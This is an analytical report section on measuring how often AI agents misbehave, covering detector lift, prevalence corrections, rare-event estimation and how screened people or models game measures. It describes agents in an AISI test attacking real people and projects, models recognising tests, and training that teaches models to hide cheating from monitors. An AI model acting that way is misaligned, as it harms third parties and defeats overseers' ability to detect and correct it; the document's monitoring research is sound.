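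The lift column supports using some of these detectors to choose which transcripts people read. With AlignmentCheck and Claude on data like AgentDojo, about 3,900 flagged transcripts would contain 88 of the 100 dangerous ones, while 3,900 chosen at random would contain 4. A second check could then remove most of the false flags. By the same standard, the detectors in the last three rows are barely worth running, or not worth running at all.

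AlignmentCheck with Claude appears in the table twice, with lifts of 23 and 3, so a company can't tell from one benchmark which result to expect on its own traffic. It can easily check the false-positive rate, because nearly all its transcripts are harmless and the share that a detector flags is almost exactly that rate. A loss of detection is much harder to notice, for the same reason that Anthropic could not measure detection in its trial on live traffic.

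Adjusting a detector's threshold until it raises the usual number of alerts can hide a drop in the share of attacks it finds. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions to restore the original alert rate on domains that were new to their detectors. The call-sequence detector then found only 12% to 27% of the attacks, compared with 68% on familiar domains.

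## Estimating whether and how often a model misbehaves from imperfect detection

A company may screen its agents' transcripts to find the dangerous ones, or only to learn whether the underlying model ever acts dangerously. Measure B is poor for the first purpose but useful for the second, which requires only one confirmed case. At a 5% false-positive rate, B flags 5,010 transcripts, and reviewing them all turns up 15 dangerous ones, or one for about every 340 reviews. Reading transcripts at random takes about 1,000 reviews per case, so B cuts the reviewing needed per case by about two thirds.

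Reading the highest-scoring transcripts first saves more reading. The top 660 transcripts by measure B have a 95% chance of including at least one that is dangerous, while the company would have to read about 3,000 at random for the same chance. The transcript that scores highest on measure A is very probably dangerous, if the bell-curve model holds for scores that extreme.

But the confirmation has to be reliable. The reviewer in the two-stage example wrongly flags 2% of harmless transcripts, and so would "confirm" about 100 of the transcripts B flags even if the model had never misbehaved. Before drawing a conclusion about the model, the company should have several people examine the case independently, or try to reproduce the behaviour.

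A single case is also weak evidence of how often the model misbehaves. If the company reads 1,000 random transcripts and finds one that is dangerous, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

### Correcting the flagged share

The share of transcripts that a measure flags can be a very bad estimate of the share that are dangerous. Measure A flags 5.09% of transcripts when only 0.1% are dangerous. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) pointed out this problem in medicine and gave the adjustment now known as the Rogan-Gladen correction. The flagged share is a mixture of true and false flags:

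flagged share = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For measure A, this is (5.09% − 5%)/(91% − 5%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in the false-positive rate ruins it:

| False-positive rate the company assumes | Estimate with A | Estimate with B |
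|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5.1% | below zero | below zero |

An error in the detection rate changes the estimate much less. If the company believed that A detected 80% of dangerous transcripts instead of 91%, its estimate would rise only to 0.11%. The correction also works well for common outcomes. If 10% of transcripts were dangerous, the same errors in the false-positive rate would leave the estimate between 9.9% and 10.1%.

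The company would need to test A on about 180,000 harmless transcripts to measure a 5% false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points. Even knowing the rate exactly wouldn't be enough, because the number of false flags varies by chance. In a batch of 100,000 transcripts, it can easily be 135 higher or lower than expected, which is more than the 91 true flags.

A stricter threshold helps. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, measure A raises about 100 false flags, give or take 20, and 46 true ones. Alternatively, the company can review the flags, discard the false ones, and estimate the rate of misbehavior by dividing the number of confirmed cases by the product of the number of transcripts screened and the detection rate. This estimate doesn't depend on the false-positive rate, but it requires 5,086 reviews.

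Published estimates of misbehaviour have the same weakness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they used the share it flagged as the forecast. After release, they used the same grader to measure the rate in real conversations.

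For GPT-5.4, the grader flagged 4.6 real replies in 100,000 for extremism. A grader that wrongly flagged 5 replies in 100,000 could have produced that figure even if there were no true cases. Agreement between the forecast and the result doesn't rule this out, because both would contain the same error.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall, but simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour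 whose rates changed by at least half.

### What finding nothing shows

Suppose the company screens n randomly drawn transcripts, reviews every flag and confirms no dangerous case. Each transcript had a chance of producing a confirmed case equal to the true rate times the detection rate. By the same reasoning that limits a false-positive rate during calibration, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

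3 / (n × detection rate)

If a search of 100,000 transcripts finds no misbehavior, the upper limit on the misbehavior rate is 0.003% when screening with measure A and 0.02% with measure B. Either search requires reviewing about 5,000 transcripts. Reading 5,000 transcripts at random and finding nothing would give a limit of 0.06%, so A makes the limit 18 times tighter and B 3 times tighter, which are the two measures' lifts.

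The detection rate in the formula must be the rate for the behaviour being measured. The lie detector described in the previous section caught nearly all instructed lies but only 2% of a large model's spontaneous ones. A company that used it on 100,000 transcripts and assumed it caught every lie would claim a limit of 0.003%. The correct limit for spontaneous lies would be 0.15%, fifty times higher.

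Williams and colleagues tackled a harder version of this problem by estimating an upper limit on the rate of any new kind of misbehaviour nobody had thought to look for. An automated audit of about 700,000 real replies by GPT-5.4 found no new kind. They concluded that any new kind occurred in fewer than 0.003% of replies. The simple formula with perfect detection would give a limit about seven times lower. Theirs is more cautious because it assumes that the audit detects a new kind only if it appears at least ten times, and because it allows for up to ten new kinds that the audit could miss. At a rate of 0.00286%, about 20 cases should appear in 700,000 replies, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. Across ten kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

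The weak point is the assumption that the audit always notices a kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times. The main evidence for this is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, a single and fairly common behaviour, in an earlier model. If the audit recognised only half the instances of some subtler behaviour, the limit for that behaviour would double. Even a rate just below the published limit would mean more than 28,000 cases of misbehaviour in a billion replies.

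### Misses among the unflagged transcripts

If a company reviews only the transcripts that measure A flags, it will find 91 dangerous ones. All of them were flagged, so A will appear to detect 100% of dangerous transcripts. If the company had used measure B instead, it would have found only 15. B would also appear to detect 100%, and the model would seem to produce about one-sixth as many dangerous transcripts. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

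An audit of unflagged transcripts corrects this if the company counts each dangerous one found as standing for all the transcripts it represents. The company can read a larger share of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more concentrated:

| Score on measure A | Transcripts | Dangerous (unknown to the company) | Number read | Each case counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
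| Flagged | 5,086 | 91 | 5,086 | 1 |
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| All the rest | 89,914 | 4 | 1,000 | 90 |

An audit like this might find one dangerous transcript in the middle group and none in the last. The estimated total would then be 91 + 5, or 96, close to the true 100. Over many audits the estimates would average 100, but individual estimates can be far off. About one audit in 23 would find a case in the last group, which would add 90 to the estimate.

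Even if the company reads 1,000 of the last group's 89,914 transcripts and finds none dangerous, about 270 dangerous ones could remain in the group, in which case A's true detection rate would be only 25%. To be confident that fewer than ten remained, the company would have to read about a quarter of the group, more than 20,000 transcripts. For the same reason, the 600 random conversations that clinicians read for *Beyond Simulations* could at best have shown that undetected failures occurred in no more than 0.5% of conversations.

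The company can learn more from each review by using a different kind of measure to choose which unflagged transcripts to read. The estimate stays valid as long as every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

### Rates too low to sample

Some failures are too rare for any of these methods. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling situations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the resulting bias, much as the audit above does. Statisticians call this general technique importance sampling.

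*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early test of methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. It used tiny language models, whose rare outputs could be counted directly by running each model on about 4 billion random inputs. Each method had to estimate, from only about 65,000 runs, how often the model produced a particular token (a word or word fragment) whose true frequency was between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Two importance-sampling methods, which searched for inputs likely to produce the token, gave the best estimates.

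Their main alternative needed no examples of the rare output. It split each of the model's internal states into two uncorrelated parts, then recombined the parts from different inputs to create billions of artificial states. This is useful if the dangerous inputs are too hard to find by searching, but it assumes that uncorrelated parts are also independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this assumption fails because extreme values are common in the models' internal states, mainly causing overestimates for rare events.

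Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and gave each one a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version does so once in 20. Suppose also that every harmful answer is 500 times more likely under the unsafe version. In 500 tries, the unsafe version produces about 25 harmful answers. Each counts as 1/500 of a case, for a total of 0.05 cases in 500 tries, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

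In tests on five models, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's activations and output probabilities, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. It can also miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version seldom produces.

Sampling one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In the direct samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. However, another language model judged which answers were harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, these errors alone would produce at least one apparent failure for 63% of the requests. Rewording a request could also change the rate of harmful answers by several orders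 of magnitude, so Angell and colleagues warn against treating the estimate for one request as a deployment rate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolated from the riskiest requests in a small test to a much larger number. They estimated, for each request, the probability that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour. They then assumed that the highest probability among n requests follows a simple curve at large n:

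highest probability ≈ 10^(−c/n^k)

The constants c and k come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest values in the test, after taking logarithms twice. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, 1% have a probability of at least 1 in a million and the single riskiest has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A curve through these two points has c = 13.5 and k = 0.176:

| Number of requests | Highest probability expected | Basis |
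|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

A test in which the model never misbehaved can therefore lead to a forecast of fairly frequent misbehaviour on the riskiest requests.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of their tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, which takes less computation than judging whole answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest request were that close, although the average error on a log scale was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared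 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Forecasts made this way depend heavily on ten requests, and a different ten could give a different line. They also assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which is unlikely if attackers adapt. The longest extrapolation tested was a factor of 1,000. Extrapolating from 1,000 test requests to a billion would be a factor of a million, and nobody can check such a forecast before deployment.

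In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. They start with random prompts and keep, for example, the 10% that produce the most severe behaviour. They then make small changes to those prompts, keeping only changes that don't reduce severity below the cutoff for that 10%, and select the most severe 10% again. If 20% of the prompts reach the target level after two such rounds, the estimated probability is 10% × 10% × 20%, or 0.2%.

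The method needs only the model's replies, so it works on closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it can take as few as 200 evaluations. But it needs a behaviour that varies in degree. Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long and repetitive replies, which do vary this way, but something like sabotage may give no sign before it happens. Their prompts are also strings of tokens drawn from another model's vocabulary, not requests from real users. They present their results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

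### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs

A rate that is accurate for the conditions in which it was measured can be badly wrong for others. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on a cybersecurity test. AI agents with access to the real internet had to find protected data on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but a human reviewer refused.

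Ten runs in 122 is 8%, but the rate varied greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure therefore depends on how many runs each model got. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used, so the usual interval for 10 in 122, about 4% to 14%, is too narrow even for describing this test.

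The 8% doesn't show how often these models act this way in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it says the public doesn't get the models in this form. The task was also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The test showed that the models can act this way, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

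Later experiments confirmed how much the rate can change. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI found complete attacks of a similar kind in 29.2% of simulated runs with GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still carried out such attacks, but only occasionally. However, The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower its attack rate.

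Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes a replay by Anthropic that started from one point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is the chance of an attack once an agent has reached that point. The deployment rate would be that chance multiplied by the share of real sessions that reach a similar point, plus the rate of attacks that begin in other ways. This route would produce about 0.8 attacks per 100,000 sessions if one session in 100,000 reached such a point, and about 830 if one in 100 did. Neither AISI's runs nor Anthropic's replay measured that share. A company could estimate it by screening its own traffic for agents that are stuck on a task and have open internet access. These situations should be more common than attacks, so counting them would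 take fewer transcripts.

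## What happens when the screened person or model can influence the measure

All the estimates so far assume that a case scores the same whether or not anyone acts on the score. That assumption becomes doubtful once people can lose their jobs over a high score, or a company can retrain a model because of one. People with the most to hide gain the most by changing their scores, so the link between measure and outcome tends to weaken first among the cases that matter most. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

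Suppose that a share g of the dangerous transcripts in the invented example come from agents whose scores look exactly like those of harmless transcripts. Then

detection rate = (1 − g) × original detection rate + g × false-positive rate

If g is one half, measure A's detection rate at 5% false positives is half of 91% plus half of 5%, or 48%.

| Share of dangerous transcripts that score like harmless ones | Dangerous flagged, of 100 | Harmless flagged | Total flagged |
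|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 4,995 | 5,086 |
| A quarter | 70 | 4,995 | 5,065 |
| Half | 48 | 4,995 | 5,043 |
| Three quarters | 27 | 4,995 | 5,022 |
| All | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

The false-positive rate is the same in every row, so checking it would not reveal that transcripts had been disguised. When half of the dangerous transcripts are disguised, the total number of flags falls by 43, well within the usual variation between batches. The company would have to read about 5,500 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 52 dangerous ones that A now misses.

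Moving the threshold doesn't help much either. To catch 80 of the 100 dangerous transcripts when half are disguised, the company would have to flag about 60,000 harmless ones.

The average detection rate can also hide the most serious failures. Suppose 10 of the 100 dangerous transcripts are disguised, and those 10 would do most of the harm. The average falls only from 91% to 83%, while the detection rate for those 10 falls from 91% to 5%.

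### Screening powerful people for malevolent traits

The central difficulty with a proposal to screen people in powerful posts for malevolent traits is that they may game the test. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann focus on four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that leaders with these traits, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes, and that similar people could do even more damage with advanced technology. They accept that the historical evidence may be biased, since historians may see more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Other supporters of screening would extend it to political candidates, civil servants and staff at AI laboratories.

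Most existing tests of these traits are questionnaires or interviews, which an intelligent person can pass by lying. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are also the best at avoiding detection. Psychiatrists mostly diagnose people who have committed crimes or whose lives have gone badly wrong, whereas someone callous but self-controlled may never see a psychiatrist or go to court. Even a physical measure, such as a brain scan, may work poorly on people who have avoided diagnosis if researchers develop it on diagnosed psychopaths.

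Althaus and Baumann therefore want "manipulation-proof" measures, meaning ones that people cannot easily game. They compare the role of these measures to that of security clearances, for which investigators already interview a candidate's former spouses, colleagues and neighbours. They consider asking former associates to rate a candidate, but note that a malevolent person may have charmed or bribed those associates. They think brain measures might be harder to manipulate, but would require substantial scientific progress. They also warn that governments could use such tests to brand opponents as psychopaths.

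Some supporters argue that even noisy screening would probably be better than none. Sceptics who have measured antisocial traits reply that harder-to-fake measures tend to be much noisier. A questionnaire that people can fake may therefore predict an individual's behaviour better than one they can't fake.

### Faking in personality tests

Research on job and university applicants gives some idea of how much people change their answers. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, compared the answers of 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria on two occasions. The first was a voluntary online study that had no effect on admission, and the second was the admission exam. Scores on all five personality traits were higher in the exam. Emotional stability rose most, from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale, or about 0.7 of a standard deviation. The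 other traits rose by 0.2 to 0.3. (The paper gives a larger effect for emotional stability, 0.92, because it divides by the spread of the changes instead of the spread of the scores.)

A rise of this size can ruin a threshold set on honest answers. A threshold for low emotional stability that flagged 5% of people in the voluntary study would flag 1% or fewer in the exam.

If everyone's score rose by the same amount, the screener could raise the threshold to match. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* explains that faking is a problem because scores shift unequally, and cites an estimate that 32% of American job applicants exaggerate their good qualities. In the Austrian study by Weissenbacher and her co-authors, more intelligent applicants raised their scores slightly more on conscientiousness and emotional stability. But all the characteristics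 measured explained less than 7% of the differences in faking on any trait, so this is weak evidence that the cleverest applicants fake the most.

The people a malevolence test is meant to find seem more inclined to fake their answers. In *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions*, Bill, Melchers and colleagues (2020) asked 711 people how they would behave in an imagined job interview. The intention to fake correlated at 0.42 with Machiavellianism, 0.29 with narcissism and 0.21 with psychopathy. Warning people that the employer would check their answers with referees made little or no difference in any of three studies. The interviews were hypothetical and participants rated their own traits, so people who hid their Machiavellianism may also have hidden their willingness to lie.

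Test designers can make faking harder. In a forced-choice questionnaire, people choose between statements that sound about equally desirable, so they can't simply agree with everything flattering. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) found that these questionnaires resist faking but don't eliminate it. Faking raised conscientiousness scores by 0.49 standard deviations with the best format and 1.27 with another. The meta-analysis also found less faking in real selection than in experiments, so laboratory results may overstate how much ordinary applicants fake.

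Researchers disagree about how much faking harms the prediction of job performance. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, found that personality tests predicted consistently better when little depended on the result. But Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, start from an earlier meta-analytic finding that faking does not affect prediction, and suggest that people need cognitive ability to fake well. If so, successful fakers may also be good at their jobs, which would preserve the correlation between test scores and job performance. In a screen for dangerous people, the same ability would help them avoid detection.

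If 1 applicant in 1,000 is dangerous and fakes perfectly, the correlation between test scores and job performance will barely change, so neither result settles whether a test can find such rare applicants.

### When noisy screening is better than none

Suppose 1,000 people are in line for senior posts, and 20 have traits that would make them dangerous there. If everyone answers honestly, a test as weak as measure B, set to flag 5% of suitable people, flags 3 of the 20 dangerous people and 49 of the 980 suitable ones. The organisation would turn down about 16 suitable people for each dangerous one. That may be acceptable if it has plenty of good candidates and keeps the results private, but it is much harder to justify if a flag publicly marks someone as malevolent.

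If everyone fakes, but the dangerous people lower their suspicion scores by 0.6 standard deviations more than the others, the faking cancels B's separation of 0.6. Among the people flagged, 1 in 50 is then dangerous, the same as in the whole group. If the dangerous people lower their scores by 0.9 more than the others, the test flags only about 3% of them, compared with 5% of suitable people, so rejecting the same number of people at random would catch more of the dangerous ones.

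Suppose a questionnaire has a separation of 1.0 when people answer honestly, and a noisier test that nobody can fake has a separation of 0.4. At a 5% false positive rate, the questionnaire detects 26% of dangerous people and the noisier test detects 11%. The noisier test is better only when about three quarters of the dangerous people can make their questionnaire scores look like those of harmless people. In the dispute over noisy measures, the sceptics may therefore be right about most applicants, while Althaus and Baumann may still be right about the few people they worry about most.

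Third, a weak test's benefit can disappear if managers trust the people who pass and relax other safeguards. Suppose that those safeguards, such as audits and shared control over decisions, would stop half of the dangerous people who take up posts from doing harm. Without a test, 10 of the 20 would do harm. With honest answers to the weak test, 17 would take up posts, and 8 or 9 would do harm. But if the safeguards then stopped only 40%, about 10 would do harm, as many as without the test. If faking meant that the test caught only 1 of the 20, a drop from 50% to 47% would be enough to cancel the benefit. A much stronger test could still be useful despite such a drop, since one as good as A without faking would leave only about 2 dangerous people in post.

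Noisy screening is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when a flag only prompts further checks and a pass doesn't relax any other precaution.

### Countermeasures against the polygraph

Polygraph examiners use the term "countermeasures" for deliberate attempts to influence the result. The National Research Council found that the polygraph's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.91 in the middle half of 52 sets of laboratory results. But those figures come from people with no training in countermeasures. A spy is likely to have more training and a much stronger motive to pass than a volunteer in a mock crime.

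In several laboratory studies, brief training made deceptive people substantially harder to detect, and most of the research suggested that examiners were poor at noticing countermeasures. The council treated these results cautiously because most came from one group of researchers and all used mock crimes. It found no research on highly motivated people with extensive training. It asked federal agencies for classified studies, but they revealed none. It still thought it reasonable to expect foreign intelligence services to try to prepare their agents for the test.

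Looking for countermeasures creates a second screening problem. Some innocent people also use them because they don't want to risk their careers on an imperfect test, and the countermeasures can make them look more deceptive. Suppose that all 10 spies among 10,000 employees use countermeasures, along with 5% of the innocent staff. Even if examiners identified users perfectly, they would find about 500 innocent people and 10 spies. Agencies told the council that using countermeasures could have the same consequences as failing the test, so a strict policy would mostly punish innocent people who feared a false positive.

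### Models that recognise a test

A language model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model recognised evaluations rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Researchers usually look for this recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they can miss it when the model doesn't write it down.

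The effect on an estimated rate of misbehaviour depends on what the model does after recognising a test. In the simplest case, it never misbehaves in the tests it recognises and otherwise behaves as it would in use:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the true rate of misbehaviour is 1%, a model that recognises 20.6% of tests and behaves well in them lowers the measured rate to about 0.8%. That is a small error compared with others in this field. If the model recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.1%, ten times too low. Recognition also weakens the upper limit that can be inferred from seeing no misbehaviour. A company that sees none in 3,000 test runs would normally put the rate below 0.1%, but if the model recognised 90% of the runs, the limit should be 1%.

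An average recognition rate can also be misleading. Tests of sabotage or deception often rely on elaborate scenarios, so a model may recognise them far more often than tests of everyday errors, which would make the measurements least reliable for the most serious behaviour.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, though. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person. This is only one model in one scenario, but it suggests that a company can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model may have thought nothing was at stake.

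### Training a model against its monitor

Training can also select for evading a monitor, even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being monitored. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks many times, gives each attempt a reward, and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more common. If the developer also reduces the reward whenever a monitor flags an attempt, the model can avoid this penalty by no longer misbehaving, or by misbehaving in a way that the monitor doesn't flag.

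Some invented rewards show why the second can win. An honest attempt at a task earns 0.6 on average because it sometimes fails. A forbidden shortcut always works and earns 1, but a flag costs 1:

| Behaviour | Chance of a flag | Average reward after penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 5% | 0.55 |
| Open shortcut | 91% | 0.09 |
| Disguised shortcut | 5% | 0.95 |

The penalty makes the open shortcut worse than an honest attempt, so training discourages it. But if the model ever produces the disguised version, training will reinforce that version more than anything else. In both cases the monitor raises fewer flags as training goes on, so the developer can't tell from the monitor alone whether the model has stopped taking the shortcut or has only learned to hide it. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning could lead it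 to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

Training against a monitor can still work. The model may never produce a disguised shortcut during training, or disguising one may take so much effort that the honest attempt earns more reward. In this example, the honest attempt would also earn more if the monitor caught more than 45% of disguised shortcuts. But the developer needs other evidence to know which of these has happened.

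One precaution is to keep the measure out of the reward. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. This removes the direct reward for harmless-looking reasoning, which should keep the reasoning more useful for monitoring. It can't remove all pressure on the reasoning, because the same network produces both the reasoning and the final answer, and training that changes one may change the other.

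### Making a measure harder to game

Some measures are hard to fake because they depend on what a person or model has actually done. A candidate can prepare for an interview in a week, but would need years to build a false record with dozens of colleagues. An AI agent can describe a deletion in innocent words, so a monitor that checks which data disappeared is harder to fool than one that reads the agent's explanation. However, evidence of actions may arrive only after the harm, and the same action may be legitimate in another session. A measure that is hard to fake can also be inaccurate, since detectors can fail on new data even when nobody is trying to evade them.

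Unannounced checks make it harder to behave well only while being tested. Some police forces secretly set up situations that test whether officers will act honestly. Such checks are expensive and intrusive, and an officer who passes one may still behave badly when more money is at stake. They can also deter misconduct if officers know that any situation might be a test.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent is to screen real sessions or build tests from them. Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations by having a new model continue them. Such a test gives a model fewer clues that it is in a test than an invented scenario does. These tests are harder to build for agents, because the developer has to imitate the files, websites and other tools an agent would use, and any flaw in the imitation can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

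A company can also keep one measure out of training and use it to check a stronger one, even if the reserved measure is weak. Suppose the company trains its agents against measure A and reserves measure B, whose errors are independent of A's. If reviewers read all 5,010 transcripts that B flags, they will find about 15 dangerous ones. Normally A would have flagged about 14 of those 15. If half of the dangerous transcripts now evade A but not B, A will have flagged only about 7, a large enough drop to notice. The check fails if whatever hides a transcript from A also hides it from B, which is likely when both rely on the same signs in the same text.

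A held-out measure also becomes less reliable if the company uses it to choose between models. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of a model that all misbehave in 1% of sessions, tests each version in 1,000 sessions and releases the one with the fewest cases. By chance, that version will usually have about 5 cases instead of 10, so its rate will look like 0.5%. Testing it again on new sessions would correct this error. But if some versions evade the measure better than others, choosing the lowest score favours the versions that evade it best, and repeating the same test won't reveal the evasion.
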